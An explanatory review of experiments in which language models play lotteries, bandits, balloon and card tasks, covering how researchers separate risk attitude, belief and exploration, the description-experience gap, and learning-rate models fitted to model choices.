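# Risk-taking by language models that learn from experience in gambling tasks

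## Choosing between gambles whose odds are unknown

Researchers have language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play text versions of lotteries, slot machines and betting markets. The model has to work out the odds from its wins and losses, and the researchers record what it chooses, how much it stakes and when it stops. Most of the games come from psychology, where researchers use them to measure how people take risks, or from the part of machine learning that studies trial and error. A model's choices can look like those of a cautious or a reckless person. This resemblance has several possible causes, and much of the difficulty in the field is telling them apart.

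*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), a set of psychology experiments for language models, includes a game with four imaginary casinos that have two slot machines each. The model is told to collect as many dollars as possible in 96 visits. At the fifth visit, for example, the prompt lists four earlier results: Machine Q in Casino 4 paid nothing, Machine B in Casino 1 paid a dollar and then nothing, and Machine R in Casino 3 paid nothing. The model is in Casino 4 again and has to choose between Machine Q and the untried Machine D. It answers with a letter. A program then draws the payoff at random (each machine pays a dollar either 75% or 25% of the time), adds the result to the list and sends the new prompt for visit six.

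A model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, do not change between visits. Its behaviour depends on those weights and on the text in its prompt. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, use the standard term "in-context learning" for picking up a task from the description and data in the prompt, with no update to the weights. Whatever the model has learned about Machine Q is therefore in the transcript, and without the transcript it knows no more about the machine than it did on the first visit. It does have general expectations from training. It can probably infer something about average returns from the word "casino", and it may recognise a famous experiment. For that reason, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, reworded the classic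 tests they used and changed the payoffs.

Experimenters also have to decide how to present the history of past rounds. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, ran the same 100-round games in two formats. In one, the rounds accumulated as an ordinary chat. In the other, each new prompt also listed every past choice and its payoff. The prompts in *DORA Explorer* (2026) replace the list with the number of times the model has pressed each button and the average reward. The model doesn't have to calculate these figures itself, so any remaining failure is more likely to come from how it chooses than from miscounting.

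These experiments are expensive because each round takes a separate call to the model. Twenty repetitions of a 100-round game need 2,000 calls. Krishnamurthy and colleagues made about 200,000 calls to GPT-3.5 alone. GPT-4 was more expensive, so they cut most of their main experiments with it to ten repetitions.

### Attitudes to risk

The terms expected value and variance come from gambles with known odds. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, give a typical example, a choice between a 50% chance of 1,000 shekels (otherwise nothing) and 450 shekels for sure. The gamble's expected value, its probability-weighted average payoff, is 500. Its variance, the average squared distance from that value, is 250,000, because both outcomes lie 500 away. The sure payment has a variance of zero.

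A risk-neutral player considers only expected value and takes the gamble. A risk-averse player will give up some expected value to avoid the spread, and may prefer the sure 450. A risk-seeking player will accept a lower expected value for the spread, and might still gamble if the sure payment were 550. Taking the gamble once doesn't show which type a player is, because the player could be risk-neutral, risk-seeking or only slightly risk-averse. To tell them apart, experimenters have to vary the sure amount or offer gambles that differ only in variance.

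In a decision from description, the player reads the payoffs and probabilities before choosing. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) introduced the best-known account of how people make such decisions, and *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) extended it to gambles with any number of outcomes. Prospect theory modifies the expected value calculation by replacing each payoff with a subjective value and each probability with a decision weight. Subjective value depends on gains and losses from a reference point, such as the money the player has now, rather than on total wealth. Its curve flattens as gains or losses grow and is steeper for losses, so losing a sum hurts more than winning it pleases (loss aversion). The decision weights exaggerate small probabilities and understate moderate and large ones. Together, the values and weights produce a fourfold pattern: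 people tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss unlikely, and to seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss likely, so the same person can buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

Prospect theory in this form assumes that the player already knows the odds. In a decision from experience, the player must learn the payoffs and probabilities from observed outcomes. Binz and Schulz (2023) point out in *Turning large language models into cognitive models* that this changes what a good player should do. The player needs exploration, which means trying an option to learn about it, as well as exploitation, which means choosing the option that looks best so far. People also treat rare events differently when they learn from experience, often in the opposite way to what prospect theory predicts.

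### The games

The simplest tasks are repeated lotteries with two options. In one of the games that Horowitz and Plonsky use, option A always gives 0 points, while option B takes away 1 point nine times in ten and gives 10 points otherwise. The player chooses 100 times and starts with no information about either option.

A bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, generalises this to any number of options, or arms, each with its own unknown distribution of payoffs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' main test has five buttons. One pays a point 60% of the time, and the other four 40%. The difference is small enough that, after a few presses of each, a worse button will often have paid more than the best one.

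The Iowa Gambling Task, which psychologists use to study patients with impaired decision-making, adds a conflict between short-term and long-term rewards. A player draws repeatedly from four decks of cards. Decks A and B give larger immediate rewards than C and D, but their penalties are heavy enough that they lose money over time, while C and D make money. The decks also differ in how often they give penalties. In the version in *BioLLMAgent* (2026), penalties come on half of the draws from A and C and a tenth of those from B and D. The usual score is the share of draws from the good decks minus the share from the bad ones. A model biased toward the letter D could score well without learning anything, so some experimenters shuffle the positions. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), any two of the four decks can be the good ones.

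In the balloon task, each pump adds points but may burst the balloon, which wipes out the points earned on that balloon, and the player can cash out at any time. In the version that *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses, the first pump bursts the balloon with probability 1/128, the second with probability 1/127 if the first did not, and so on. A player who plans *k* pumps therefore keeps the points with probability (128 − *k*)/128. With one point per pump, the expected gain is *k*(128 − *k*)/128, which is highest at 64 pumps.

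*CogBench* mixes three kinds of balloon, whose chances of bursting on the first pump are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/128. If the chances climb in the same way, the best plans are 4, 16 and 64 pumps. A model that always aims for 16 pumps plays the 1/32 balloons perfectly, bursts every 1/8 balloon and stops far too early on the 1/128 balloons. *CogBench* measures risk-taking by the model's average number of pumps, which would not show these differences.

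When a model plays a slot machine with a balance, it must also decide how much to stake and when to quit. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) starts the model with $100. Each prompt gives the current balance and the history of bets, and the model either bets again or stops. Each bet has a 30% chance of winning and pays three times the stake, so a dollar staked returns 90 cents on average. The game ends when the model quits or runs out of money (bankruptcy). Only some of the prompts include the win rate, and a model that keeps betting after reading the odds is making a different mistake from one that is still learning them.

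The games also differ in what the player sees after a choice. Partial feedback shows only the payoff of the chosen option, while full feedback also shows what the other options would have paid. Bandits normally give partial feedback, but Horowitz and Plonsky gave full feedback in all their lotteries. *Experience and rationality under risk* lists a third design from research on people, the sampling paradigm, in which players first draw from each option as often as they like at no cost and then make a single choice that counts.

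With partial feedback, the player can learn about an option only by taking it and accepting the result, so exploring can mean giving up a better payoff. When the player sees the payoffs of all options, it learns the same whatever it chooses and can take the option that looks best. The balloon task falls between the two. A player that cashes out after ten pumps learns that the balloon could survive ten, but not when it would have burst.

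### Three reasons to avoid a gamble

In one lottery, button A always pays 0, while button B loses 1 nine times in ten and otherwise wins 10. The expected value of B is 0.1, so a risk-neutral player who knew the odds would always press B. With partial feedback, a model might try B for a while and then press A for the rest of the game.

The model may have the odds right but dislike risk, in which case its choice reflects a preference rather than an error. The standard deviation of B is 3.3 points, and a tenth of a point per round is a small gain relative to swings of that size.

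The model may instead have plenty of evidence but a wrong estimate. B is worth pressing only if the chance of the prize is above one in eleven, or about 9.1%, which is barely below the true 10%. A model that gives extra weight to the last few outcomes, which are mostly losses, will easily estimate a chance lower than that. At that estimate, A is the correct choice even for a risk-neutral player.

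Or the model may have interpreted its evidence correctly but collected too little of it. Five presses of B bring no prize 59% of the time, and the average payoff is then −1. That average accurately describes the five presses, but a player who then gives up B for good will never see the prize that would raise it.

Risk-taking can arise in the same ways. If B instead wins 1 nine times in ten and otherwise loses 10, its expected value is −0.1. A model that keeps pressing B may have a preference for risk, underestimate the chance of a loss, or not have had a loss yet.

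Hertwig and Wulff warn that the frequencies a player experiences can differ from the true probabilities, and that the difference shrinks slowly. Even 100 outcomes of the first lottery contain nine prizes or fewer about 45% of the time. B has then lost money overall, and a player who averages the outcomes perfectly will prefer A. A fair test therefore compares a model's belief with the history in its prompt, not with the odds that the experimenter programmed.

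Psychologists have often overlooked the distinction between known and unknown odds. De Groot and Thurik (2018), in *Disentangling Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that the balloon task cannot measure a pure attitude to risk, because players do not know the chance of a burst. They classified 350 articles that used the task or a common risk questionnaire, and found that only 7.1% handled the distinction correctly. In their view, the card decks shift gradually from unknown to known odds as the player learns. Results from either game therefore need more support before they count as evidence of a model's attitude to risk.

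One way to get that support is to state the odds. If a model still avoids B after reading the exact payoffs and probabilities, the reason can't be missing evidence or a misread history, though the model may still miscalculate. If the model stops avoiding B, that does not prove that the earlier belief was false. People tend to prefer known odds to unknown ones even when they have no reason to think the unknown ones are worse, and a model might do the same.

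A cleaner test of preference for risk holds expected value constant. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, the model can invest in a 10% chance of 9 times its stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times or a 50% chance of 1.8 times. In the runs with open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), all three return an average of 90 cents per dollar, but the first has nine times the variance of the last. It is therefore hard to explain a consistent preference for the first as an attempt to earn higher returns.

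Beliefs are harder to measure. An experimenter can ask the model to estimate the odds and compare its answer with the record, but the model may not base its choices on that estimate. The experimenter can also infer beliefs from the choices. *CogBench* does this by fitting a learning rate, which is the fraction of the gap between expected and received payoff by which an estimate changes after each outcome. With a learning rate of 0.2, an estimate of 0.50 rises to 0.60 after a payoff of 1. Li and colleagues fit separate numbers for learning, loss aversion and the consistency of choices in the card task. Such fits are useful, but a short run of choices may not be enough to tell whether a model that abandons a deck after one large penalty is learning fast or is very averse to losses.

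A failure to gather information is the easiest of the three to detect, because the number of times a model tried each option is recorded. Full feedback, or a prepared history with equal numbers of outcomes for both options, removes the problem. If the avoidance disappears under those conditions, it was probably caused by too few tries, but if it persists, the cause must be taste or belief. Horowitz and Plonsky's results are therefore easier to interpret than most, because their lotteries gave full feedback.

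### What counts as playing well

The first standard is a risk-neutral player who knows the odds. This player stops at 64 pumps on the balloon described above and leaves the slot machine without placing a bet. The standard is exact, but it does not measure prudence. Li and colleagues also used a game with stated odds, in which a coin lies hidden under one of ten boxes, red or blue, and the player bets up to 95% of its score on the colour. The strategy with the highest expected score always bets 95% on the more common colour. With six boxes of one colour and four of the other, that bet loses four times in ten, and a single loss leaves the player with a twentieth of its score. The standard is also not quite fair to a player who has not been given the odds, since a first bet on an unfamiliar machine also reveals something about its odds.

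Human participants provide a second comparison. Li and colleagues recruited 360 people, 120 for each of their three tasks, with an average age of about 19. Horowitz and Plonsky recruited 110 people online and paid a bonus that depended on points. These people had money at stake, and they had to remember past rounds that the models could reread. They also do not play especially well. *Development and Validation of a New Risk-Taking Game* reports that people typically stop too early in the balloon task to earn the most. How closely a model resembles people is therefore a separate question from how well it plays.

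A third way to judge models on bandit tasks is to compare them with standard algorithms. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use two that explore well. Upper confidence bound (UCB) gives a bonus to arms it has tried less, and Thompson sampling picks each arm with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. They also include the greedy algorithm as a deliberately poor comparison. It tries every arm once, then always picks the one with the highest average reward so far. In some fraction of games, it never returns to the best arm, however long the game lasts.

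The usual score in these comparisons is regret, the expected payoff lost by not always choosing the best option. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes minimising regret as the learning goal of bandit algorithms. With the five buttons above, each press of a wrong button loses 0.2 points on average, so a player who chose at random for 100 rounds would have an expected regret of 16 points. Regret can also be averaged per choice. Binz and Schulz found an average of 2.33 for people and 7.21 for LLaMA, an early open-weight model from Meta, on a two-option task.

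Regret does not account for a player's attitude to risk. It rises whenever a risk-averse player makes a safe choice that lowers the expected payoff, even if the player knew the odds. The five-button game happens to avoid this problem. A button that pays a point 60% of the time and one that pays a point 40% of the time have the same variance, 0.24, so a player who likes or dislikes variance has no reason on that basis to prefer either. High regret in this game therefore points to a problem with beliefs or exploration.

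## Rare events when odds are read and when outcomes are seen

People who read that a prize has a 10% chance tend to choose as if the chance were higher, while people who learn about the same prize by pressing a button and watching the results tend to choose as if it were lower. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. Like the second group, a language model partway through a game has a record of outcomes as its evidence, and researchers have started to ask whether it treats rare events as people do.

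### The human evidence

In a choice between $3 for sure and an 80% chance of $4, the rare event is the 20% chance of getting nothing. Only 20% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants took the gamble when they read the odds. Barron and Erev (2003) instead had people choose repeatedly between two buttons and see what each press paid, and 63% took the gamble. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, point out that the experiments differ in two ways, since Barron and Erev's participants learned from outcomes and also made many choices instead of one.

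To separate the two, they gave 100 students in Haifa problems that called for a single choice. Half read the odds, and the other half sampled freely from two buttons before choosing one for a real draw. The table gives the share of students who chose the option with the higher expected value. All gambles pay 0 otherwise.

| Higher expected value | Other option | Chose the higher after reading the odds | Chose the higher after sampling |
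|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with 80% | 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 4 with 20% | 3 with 25% | 64% | 44% |
| −3 for sure | −32 with 10% | 64% | 28% |
| −3 for sure | −4 with 80% | 28% | 56% |
| 32 with 10% | 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 32 with 2.5% | 3 with 25% | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differ by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if students underweight rare events after sampling. Only the difference in the second row could plausibly be due to chance. Most of the students who sampled turned down a 10% chance of winning 32 and accepted a 10% chance of losing 32, as if neither were likely to happen, so sampling did not make them generally bolder or more timid.

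Part of the explanation is that the students had often not seen the rare event. The median student made 15 draws per problem, about seven from each button. The chance of missing a 10% event in seven draws is 0.9⁷, or 48%. In the problem with a 10% chance of 32, 18 of the 25 students never saw the prize. Even with more draws, people are more likely to see a rare event too seldom than too often. Out of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times, 392 will see a 10% event less often than the expected two times, and 323 will see it more often. The students' choices followed their samples closely. Of the 19 who saw the 32 less often than its probability implied, one chose the button that offered it, compared with four of the other six.

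Later research has also found the gap, though it is smaller than in the first study. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Choice rates differed by 9.7 percentage points on average between reading the odds and sampling outcomes. The difference was about 20 points when one option was a sure payment, and on the same measure it nearly disappeared when both options were risky. People who could decide when to stop sampling made a median of 20 draws, and in 36% of cases they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. Wulff and colleagues conclude that small samples are the largest cause of the gap.

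A gap between choices from description and choices from experience remained even when sampling error was close to zero, so sampling error is not the only cause. Hertwig and Erev (2009), in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, make the same point using full feedback. A player with full feedback will almost certainly see a 10% event within a hundred rounds, yet rare events still have too little influence on choices. Misjudged frequencies don't seem to be the reason, because people's estimates are about right or slightly too high when researchers ask for them. A person can therefore report a 10% chance and still choose as if it were lower.

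One possible explanation for the remaining gap is recency, the habit of giving the latest outcomes more weight. A rare event is seldom among the latest outcomes, so a player with this habit will usually neglect it. In the Haifa experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half only 59%. Later studies found a much weaker recency effect. Wulff and colleagues found it only where people could choose when to stop, which may be because people stop drawing once a button looks good, so their last draws agree with their choice. Another possible explanation is that people recall a few past rounds and choose whichever option did better in them. Hertwig and Erev report that, in a competition to predict people's choices from experience, all the leading models represented people as recalling about five experiences with each option.

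### One hundred rounds with both payoffs shown

Horowitz and Plonsky gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two inexpensive models from 2024, four games with full feedback, so missing outcomes are not a problem. Each model played each game 40 times in both history formats, while each of the 110 people played only one game. In the table, "chat" is the plain conversation and "list" is the format that repeated the history in every prompt. The figures are the percentage of rounds in which the player chose B.

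| Game | Option A | Option B | Gemini, list | Gemini, chat | GPT, list | GPT, chat | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | 74 | 85 | 90 | 82 | 71 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 (90%) or 10 (10%) | 16 | 14 | 33 | 49 | 28 |
| 3 | 6 or 0 (50% each) | 8 or 0, paying in the same rounds as A | 96 | 67 | 77 | 59 | 91 |
| 4 | 6 or 0 (50% each) | 9 or 0, paying when A does not | 61 | 50 | 53 | 51 | 65 |

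B has a lower expected value than A in game 1 (−0.1 against 0) and a higher one in the other three games. Both people and models still favoured B in game 1, and they favoured A in game 2, although GPT in the chat format was almost evenly split there. Both results suggest that people and models underweighted the rare event, and in most cases the models did so more strongly.

A player that simply picks whichever option paid more in the previous round would produce the same figures. In game 1, B beats A in nine rounds out of ten, so this player picks B 90% of the time and loses 0.09 points per round on average. In game 2, A beats B in nine rounds out of ten, so it picks B only 10% of the time. It could look risk-seeking in the first game and risk-averse in the second, even though it has no attitude to risk. No fixed liking or dislike of variance could explain both results either, because the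 two versions of B are mirror images with identical variance.

The real models behaved much like this player. With the full list in its prompt, GPT chose B in 90% of game 1 rounds, and 98% of its choices were the option that had just paid more. In game 2, Gemini chose the option that had just paid more in 93% of rounds with the list and 96% without it. Over all four games, the rule of choosing the option that had just paid more matched between 78% and 91% of the models' choices, depending on model and format, and 67% of people's. Horowitz and Plonsky also tested a rule that picks the option with the higher average payoff so far, which matched between 51% and 67% of the models' choices and 65% of people's.

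Bad luck in the outcomes explains little of this. In game 1, a player who averaged every past round correctly would choose B a little under half the time, but the models chose it 71% to 90% of the time. The evidence was in the prompt, and when the models had the list, the averages were easy to work out.

A different rule, win-stay lose-shift, better fits GPT's choices in the chat format. A player following this rule repeats a choice that has just paid something positive and otherwise switches. The rule matched 88% of GPT's chat choices across the games and 92% in game 2. A player following it in game 2 alternates most of the time, because A's 0 and B's usual −1 both trigger a switch, and chooses B about 53% of the time. GPT chose B 49% of the time, which is the result closest to giving the rare prize its due weight, but it probably did so without weighing the prize.

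Games 3 and 4 test the correlation effect, which is that people learn quickly to choose the better option when it is never worse than the alternative, and slowly when it is better on average but often pays less. In game 3, B pays at least as much as A in every round, so a player should choose it whatever their attitude to risk. People chose B 91% of the time, and GPT in the chat format chose it 59% of the time. A player who chose whichever option paid more in the previous round, and chose at random after rounds in which both paid nothing, would pick B 75% of the time, close to the 77% for GPT with the list.

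In game 4, B's average lead is wider, at 4.5 points to 3, but A gives more points in half the rounds. Copying the last winner therefore means choosing B half the time. Three of the four combinations of model and format ended up choosing B 50% to 53% of the time, and in the chat format both models copied the last winner in practically every round. Only Gemini with the list improved as people did, though people improved mostly in the early rounds and Gemini improved steadily throughout.

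Although the totals in games 1 and 2 were similar, models and people also reacted differently to the rare event. After B lost 10 points, the models avoided it in the next round and had almost entirely returned to it the round after. People were most willing to choose B three rounds after the loss, then gradually became warier of it. Earlier studies found that this delayed caution is strongest about 12 to 15 rounds after the event. People were also more likely to switch after any surprise, even towards the option that had just done badly. Those who had chosen A and then saw B lose 10 moved to B 58% of the time, compared with 48% after seeing B win 1. None of the models showed either pattern.

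Horowitz and Plonsky think the human wave comes from searching for patterns in the sequence, which doesn't help when the outcomes are random. They suggest that models favour the latest outcome because the next words in ordinary text depend mostly on what came just before, but their experiment does not test this. The two models neglected rare events when given a record of outcomes, but no version of the games stated the odds, so the experiment does not show whether the same models would have chosen differently after reading the probabilities.

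### Stated odds against lists of outcomes

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, made that comparison with 20 models and 360 people in the United States. They used three pairs of gambles:

- a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96;
- an 80% chance of 5,000 or 3,500 for sure;
- a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4.

Each pair also came in a version with losses instead of gains. A model either read the odds or received a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option, drawn at random from the same odds. It then made one choice and never saw the result. Ge and colleagues varied the order of the options and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. This made 324 questions per model, and they asked each one ten times.

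The researchers correlated each model's choice rates across all the questions with those of a risk-neutral player. The models from the large commercial developers and from DeepSeek fell into two groups. The correlations were between 0.86 and 1 for three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and below 0.5 for the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the risk-neutral player's, but the conversational models did not resemble people much either. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 with the human choices.

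Replacing the odds with lists moved all seven models' choices away from those of a risk-neutral player. The shift was modest for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. People, by contrast, made choices closer to risk-neutral when they saw lists. Among the smaller open-weight models, the reasoning versions stayed closer to the risk-neutral player than the conversational versions did, but nearly all of these models shifted a long way. The small shift therefore applies to the strongest reasoning models in the test, not to reasoning models in general.

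Even a model that averages the payoffs correctly should shift somewhat. In the first pair, the expected values are 33 and 32.64, so close that in two lists of 100 payoffs the worse option will have the higher average almost half the time. Choosing that option will then look like an error against the true odds. But the reasoning models received lists of the same kind and shifted much less, so chance differences between the lists cannot explain the large shift in the conversational models. The size of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, doesn't explain it either, because a list of 100 payoffs fills a tiny part of the window and many models chose more rationally with 100 payoffs than with 20.

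It is much less clear that conversational models underweight rare events in lists. Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices, with one number describing how each model weights probabilities. A value below 1 means that small probabilities get too much weight, and a value above 1 means that they get too little. For the lists, the estimates are 0.72 for DeepSeek-Chat, 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for Gemini Flash, which would mean that these models overweight small chances. The reasoning models and Claude Haiku are close to 1. GPT-4.1's estimate was 2.17 when it read the odds, so it shows the human gap in reverse.

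These estimates are not very reliable, and Ge and colleagues themselves advise caution. When they fitted the more common version of prospect theory to the same choices, DeepSeek-Chat's estimate changed from 0.72 (strong overweighting) to 2.51 (strong underweighting). GPT-5.1's estimate with stated odds is 0.81, but the reported 95% interval, 1.14 to 1.22, does not contain it. Three pairs of gambles are too few to determine how a model weighs probabilities, and the first pair contains no rare event.

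A clearer finding is that the conversational models' choices depended less on the payoffs when they read them from lists. The fit includes a measure of decisiveness, which is near zero for a player who chooses at random and cannot exceed 1,000. With gains, it dropped from 221 to about 5 for Claude Haiku and from 181 to 11 for DeepSeek-Chat. GPT-5.1 went from 1,000 to 460, which is still very decisive. Low values can occur without random choice because the conversational models were strongly influenced by which option came first, and a formula that contains only payoffs and probabilities treats that influence as noise. Much of the gap between their choices when reading odds and when seeing outcomes may come from such habits rather than from how they weigh rare events.

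### The case for mathematical training

Because a reasoning model and a conversational model from the same company can differ in size, training data and much else, Ge and colleagues also compared open-weight models that come in both versions. Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) has a general version and one trained for mathematics. Qwen3-30B (Alibaba) and Olmo 3 7B (Allen Institute for AI) each have a conversational version and a "thinking" version. In all three pairs, the version trained to reason was closer to the risk-neutral player. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the main difference between reasoning and conversational models.

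The advantage did not always carry over to lists. With stated odds, decisiveness for gains was 57 in the general Qwen2.5 model and 1,000 in the mathematical one, but the mathematical model's figure was only 7 with lists. The thinking versions of Qwen3 and Olmo had much higher figures with lists, at 668 and 1,000, compared with 17 and about 5 for their conversational versions. Reading odds from a list also requires counting, which a small model may do badly even if it can multiply a payoff by a probability.

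Ge and colleagues tested six intermediate stages of the Olmo models, which the Allen Institute publishes. Most of the difference between the conversational and thinking versions was present after the first stage, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. Later stages, which train on preferences between answers and on problems with checkable solutions, had no consistent effect. But the conversational 7B model started from the thinking model's first stage, so it had already received part of the reasoning training. Its later training still made it behave like other conversational models. Mathematical training may be necessary for near risk-neutral choices, but it was not enough here.

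The paired models also differ in that a thinking model writes out its working before it answers, while a conversational model that has to reply with "A" or "B" usually does not. The benefit could come from the working itself rather than from anything that training taught the model about gambles. The requests for explanations provide some evidence on this but don't settle it. Asking for one sentence brought most models closer to risk-neutral choices, while asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of that shift in the conversational ones. Ge and colleagues asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose first and justify the choice afterwards. They did not test the two orders separately. Having conversational models do the arithmetic before choosing would be an easy way to find out how much of the difference is due to training.

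### What a printed list leaves out

Ge and colleagues call their result a description-history gap to distinguish it from the human one, and the different name is justified. A student in Haifa decided which button to press and when to stop, saw the outcomes one at a time and had to remember them. A model given a printed list doesn't decide what to sample, and it can consult every outcome when it chooses. The experimenter sets the list's length at 20 or 100 outcomes, so stopping too soon, the main cause of the human gap, can't contribute to the model's.

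Research on people suggests that choices depend on what information a player has, and not only on how the player gets it. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, note that people who sample know only the frequencies in their sample, while people who read the odds know the true probabilities. A sample therefore gives less assurance that one option is better. Suppose the choice is between $2 for sure and a gamble that has paid $0 four times and $12 once. The gamble's average so far is $2.40, but five draws are weak evidence. Klingebiel and Zhu included a condition in which people read a description of a sample instead of drawing it, much as a model reads a printed list of payoffs. They found that people's choices respond to how much confidence a sample can support. A model that chose less firmly from a list of 20 payoffs than from stated odds would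 therefore not necessarily be making a mistake, though it would be harder to justify a choice that depended on the order of the options.

The two experiments with models suggest opposite things about rare events, but they do not contradict each other. In Horowitz and Plonsky's games, a model made 100 choices and saw a new result after each one, so it always had a latest outcome to copy. Ge and colleagues asked for one choice from a finished list. A model could follow the last payoff in the repeated games and read the list in some other way. The models also come from different generations. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash are conversational models, and nobody seems to have run the four repeated games on the reasoning models that did well with lists. Given how those reasoning models handled the lists, they would probably choose B nearly every time in game 3 and well under 90% of the time in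 game 1.

The card task is closer to human experience because a player learns about a deck only by drawing from it. Li and colleagues found that the frequency of a deck's penalties influenced the models they tested more than it influenced people. People divided their draws between the two good decks more evenly than the models did. A preference for a deck with rare penalties would be consistent with underweighting rare events, but a player who dislikes every loss regardless of its size would also prefer that deck.

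No one appears to have published a direct replication of the free-sampling experiment with language models, though it would be easy to run. One copy of a model could sample freely and then choose, a second could receive the first one's draws as a list, and a third could read the true odds. Any difference between the first two would come from how they received the draws, since the draws would be the same. If the first two agreed but differed from the third, the most likely cause would be what the sample happened to contain or how firmly it supported a choice.

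## How wins and losses change what models choose next

In Horowitz and Plonsky's repeated lotteries, language models mostly chose whichever option had just paid more. This habit is the extreme case of a learning rule that psychologists use to describe people and animals. Under this rule, a player estimates what each option pays and adjusts the estimate after every outcome. Researchers now fit the rule to models' choices to measure how strongly wins and losses affect those choices.

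### The learning rule

Let *Q* be the player's current estimate of what an option pays, *r* the payoff that the option has just produced, and α the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. After each outcome the player updates the estimate:

*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*)

The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old *Q*. Psychologists call the difference *r* − *Q* the prediction error. It is positive when the payoff is better than expected.

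Suppose a slot machine pays 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the player starts with an estimate of 0.50. The table gives the estimate after each payoff.

| Payoff | α = 0.2 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0 |

With α = 1 the old estimate cancels out, so the new estimate equals the last payoff. With α = 0.8 the last payoff makes up 80% of the final estimate and the first payoff about 0.1%. With α = 0.2 the last payoff makes up 20%, the first payoff 8%, and the starting value a third.

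A second rule turns estimates into choices. Under the softmax rule, the probability of choosing option *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(β*Q*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*b*))

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over every option *b* on offer, including *a*. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how closely choices follow the estimates. A player with β = 0 chooses at random, and a player with a very large β always takes the option with the highest estimate. If a second machine has an estimate of 0.50 and β is 5, the player with α = 0.2 will choose the first machine 54% of the time after these payoffs, and the player with α = 0.8 only 18% of the time. Neither has any attitude to risk.

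With full feedback, α = 1 and a very large β, the player picks whichever option paid most in the last round. Averaging all past payoffs correctly requires a learning rate that falls over time. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, works out the rate for a machine that either pays or doesn't, when the player starts by treating every win rate as equally likely. After *n* outcomes, the learning rate for the next one should be 1/(*n* + 3), which is 1/3 for the first outcome, 1/4 for the second and 1/102 for the hundredth. The five payoffs above would give this player an estimate of 4/7, or 0.57.

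### Payoffs that count by comparison

People partly judge a payoff by what else was on offer, so *r* in the learning rule need not be the payoff in dollars. A machine that pays $21 looks poor beside one that pays $24 and good beside one that pays $18. These relative values are enough for choosing within a familiar pair, but they can mislead when the machines appear in new combinations.

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) tested models from 2023 for this bias in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*. They used eight slot machines in four fixed pairs, with average payoffs of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. In the learning phase, they gave each model every pair five times and showed it both payoffs each time. By the fifth trial with a pair, GPT-4 Turbo chose the better machine 99% of the time and Llama-2-70B 82%. Two weaker models learned too little for the researchers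 to analyse further.

The models then took a transfer test, choosing once between every possible pair of machines. They got no new feedback, but the payoffs from the learning phase were still in the prompt. The table covers the choices in which the lower-paying machine had been the better one in its original pair, and shows the percentage of runs in which the model chose the higher-paying machine.

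| Average payoffs | GPT-4 Turbo, plain list | GPT-4 Turbo, comparisons stated | GPT-4 Turbo, estimates first | Llama, plain list | Llama, comparisons stated | Llama, estimates first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18 or $21 | 17 | 3 | 97 | 50 | 13 | 80 |
| $24 or $27 | 13 | 3 | 100 | 53 | 17 | 80 |
| $30 or $33 | 13 | 3 | 80 | 47 | 10 | 93 |
| $18 or $27 | 80 | 31 | 93 | 63 | 17 | 100 |
| $24 or $33 | 57 | 14 | 97 | 57 | 17 | 93 |
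| $18 or $33 | 90 | 63 | 100 | 87 | 20 | 97 |

With the plain list, GPT-4 Turbo usually accepted $3 less to choose a machine that had paid more than the other in its pair. This bias grew in both models when each line of the history also stated how much more or less one machine had paid than the other. Llama then preferred the $18 machine to the $33 one in 24 of 30 runs. Telling the models to estimate each machine's payoff before choosing almost eliminated the bias, but asking them to rate their feelings about the machines made little difference.

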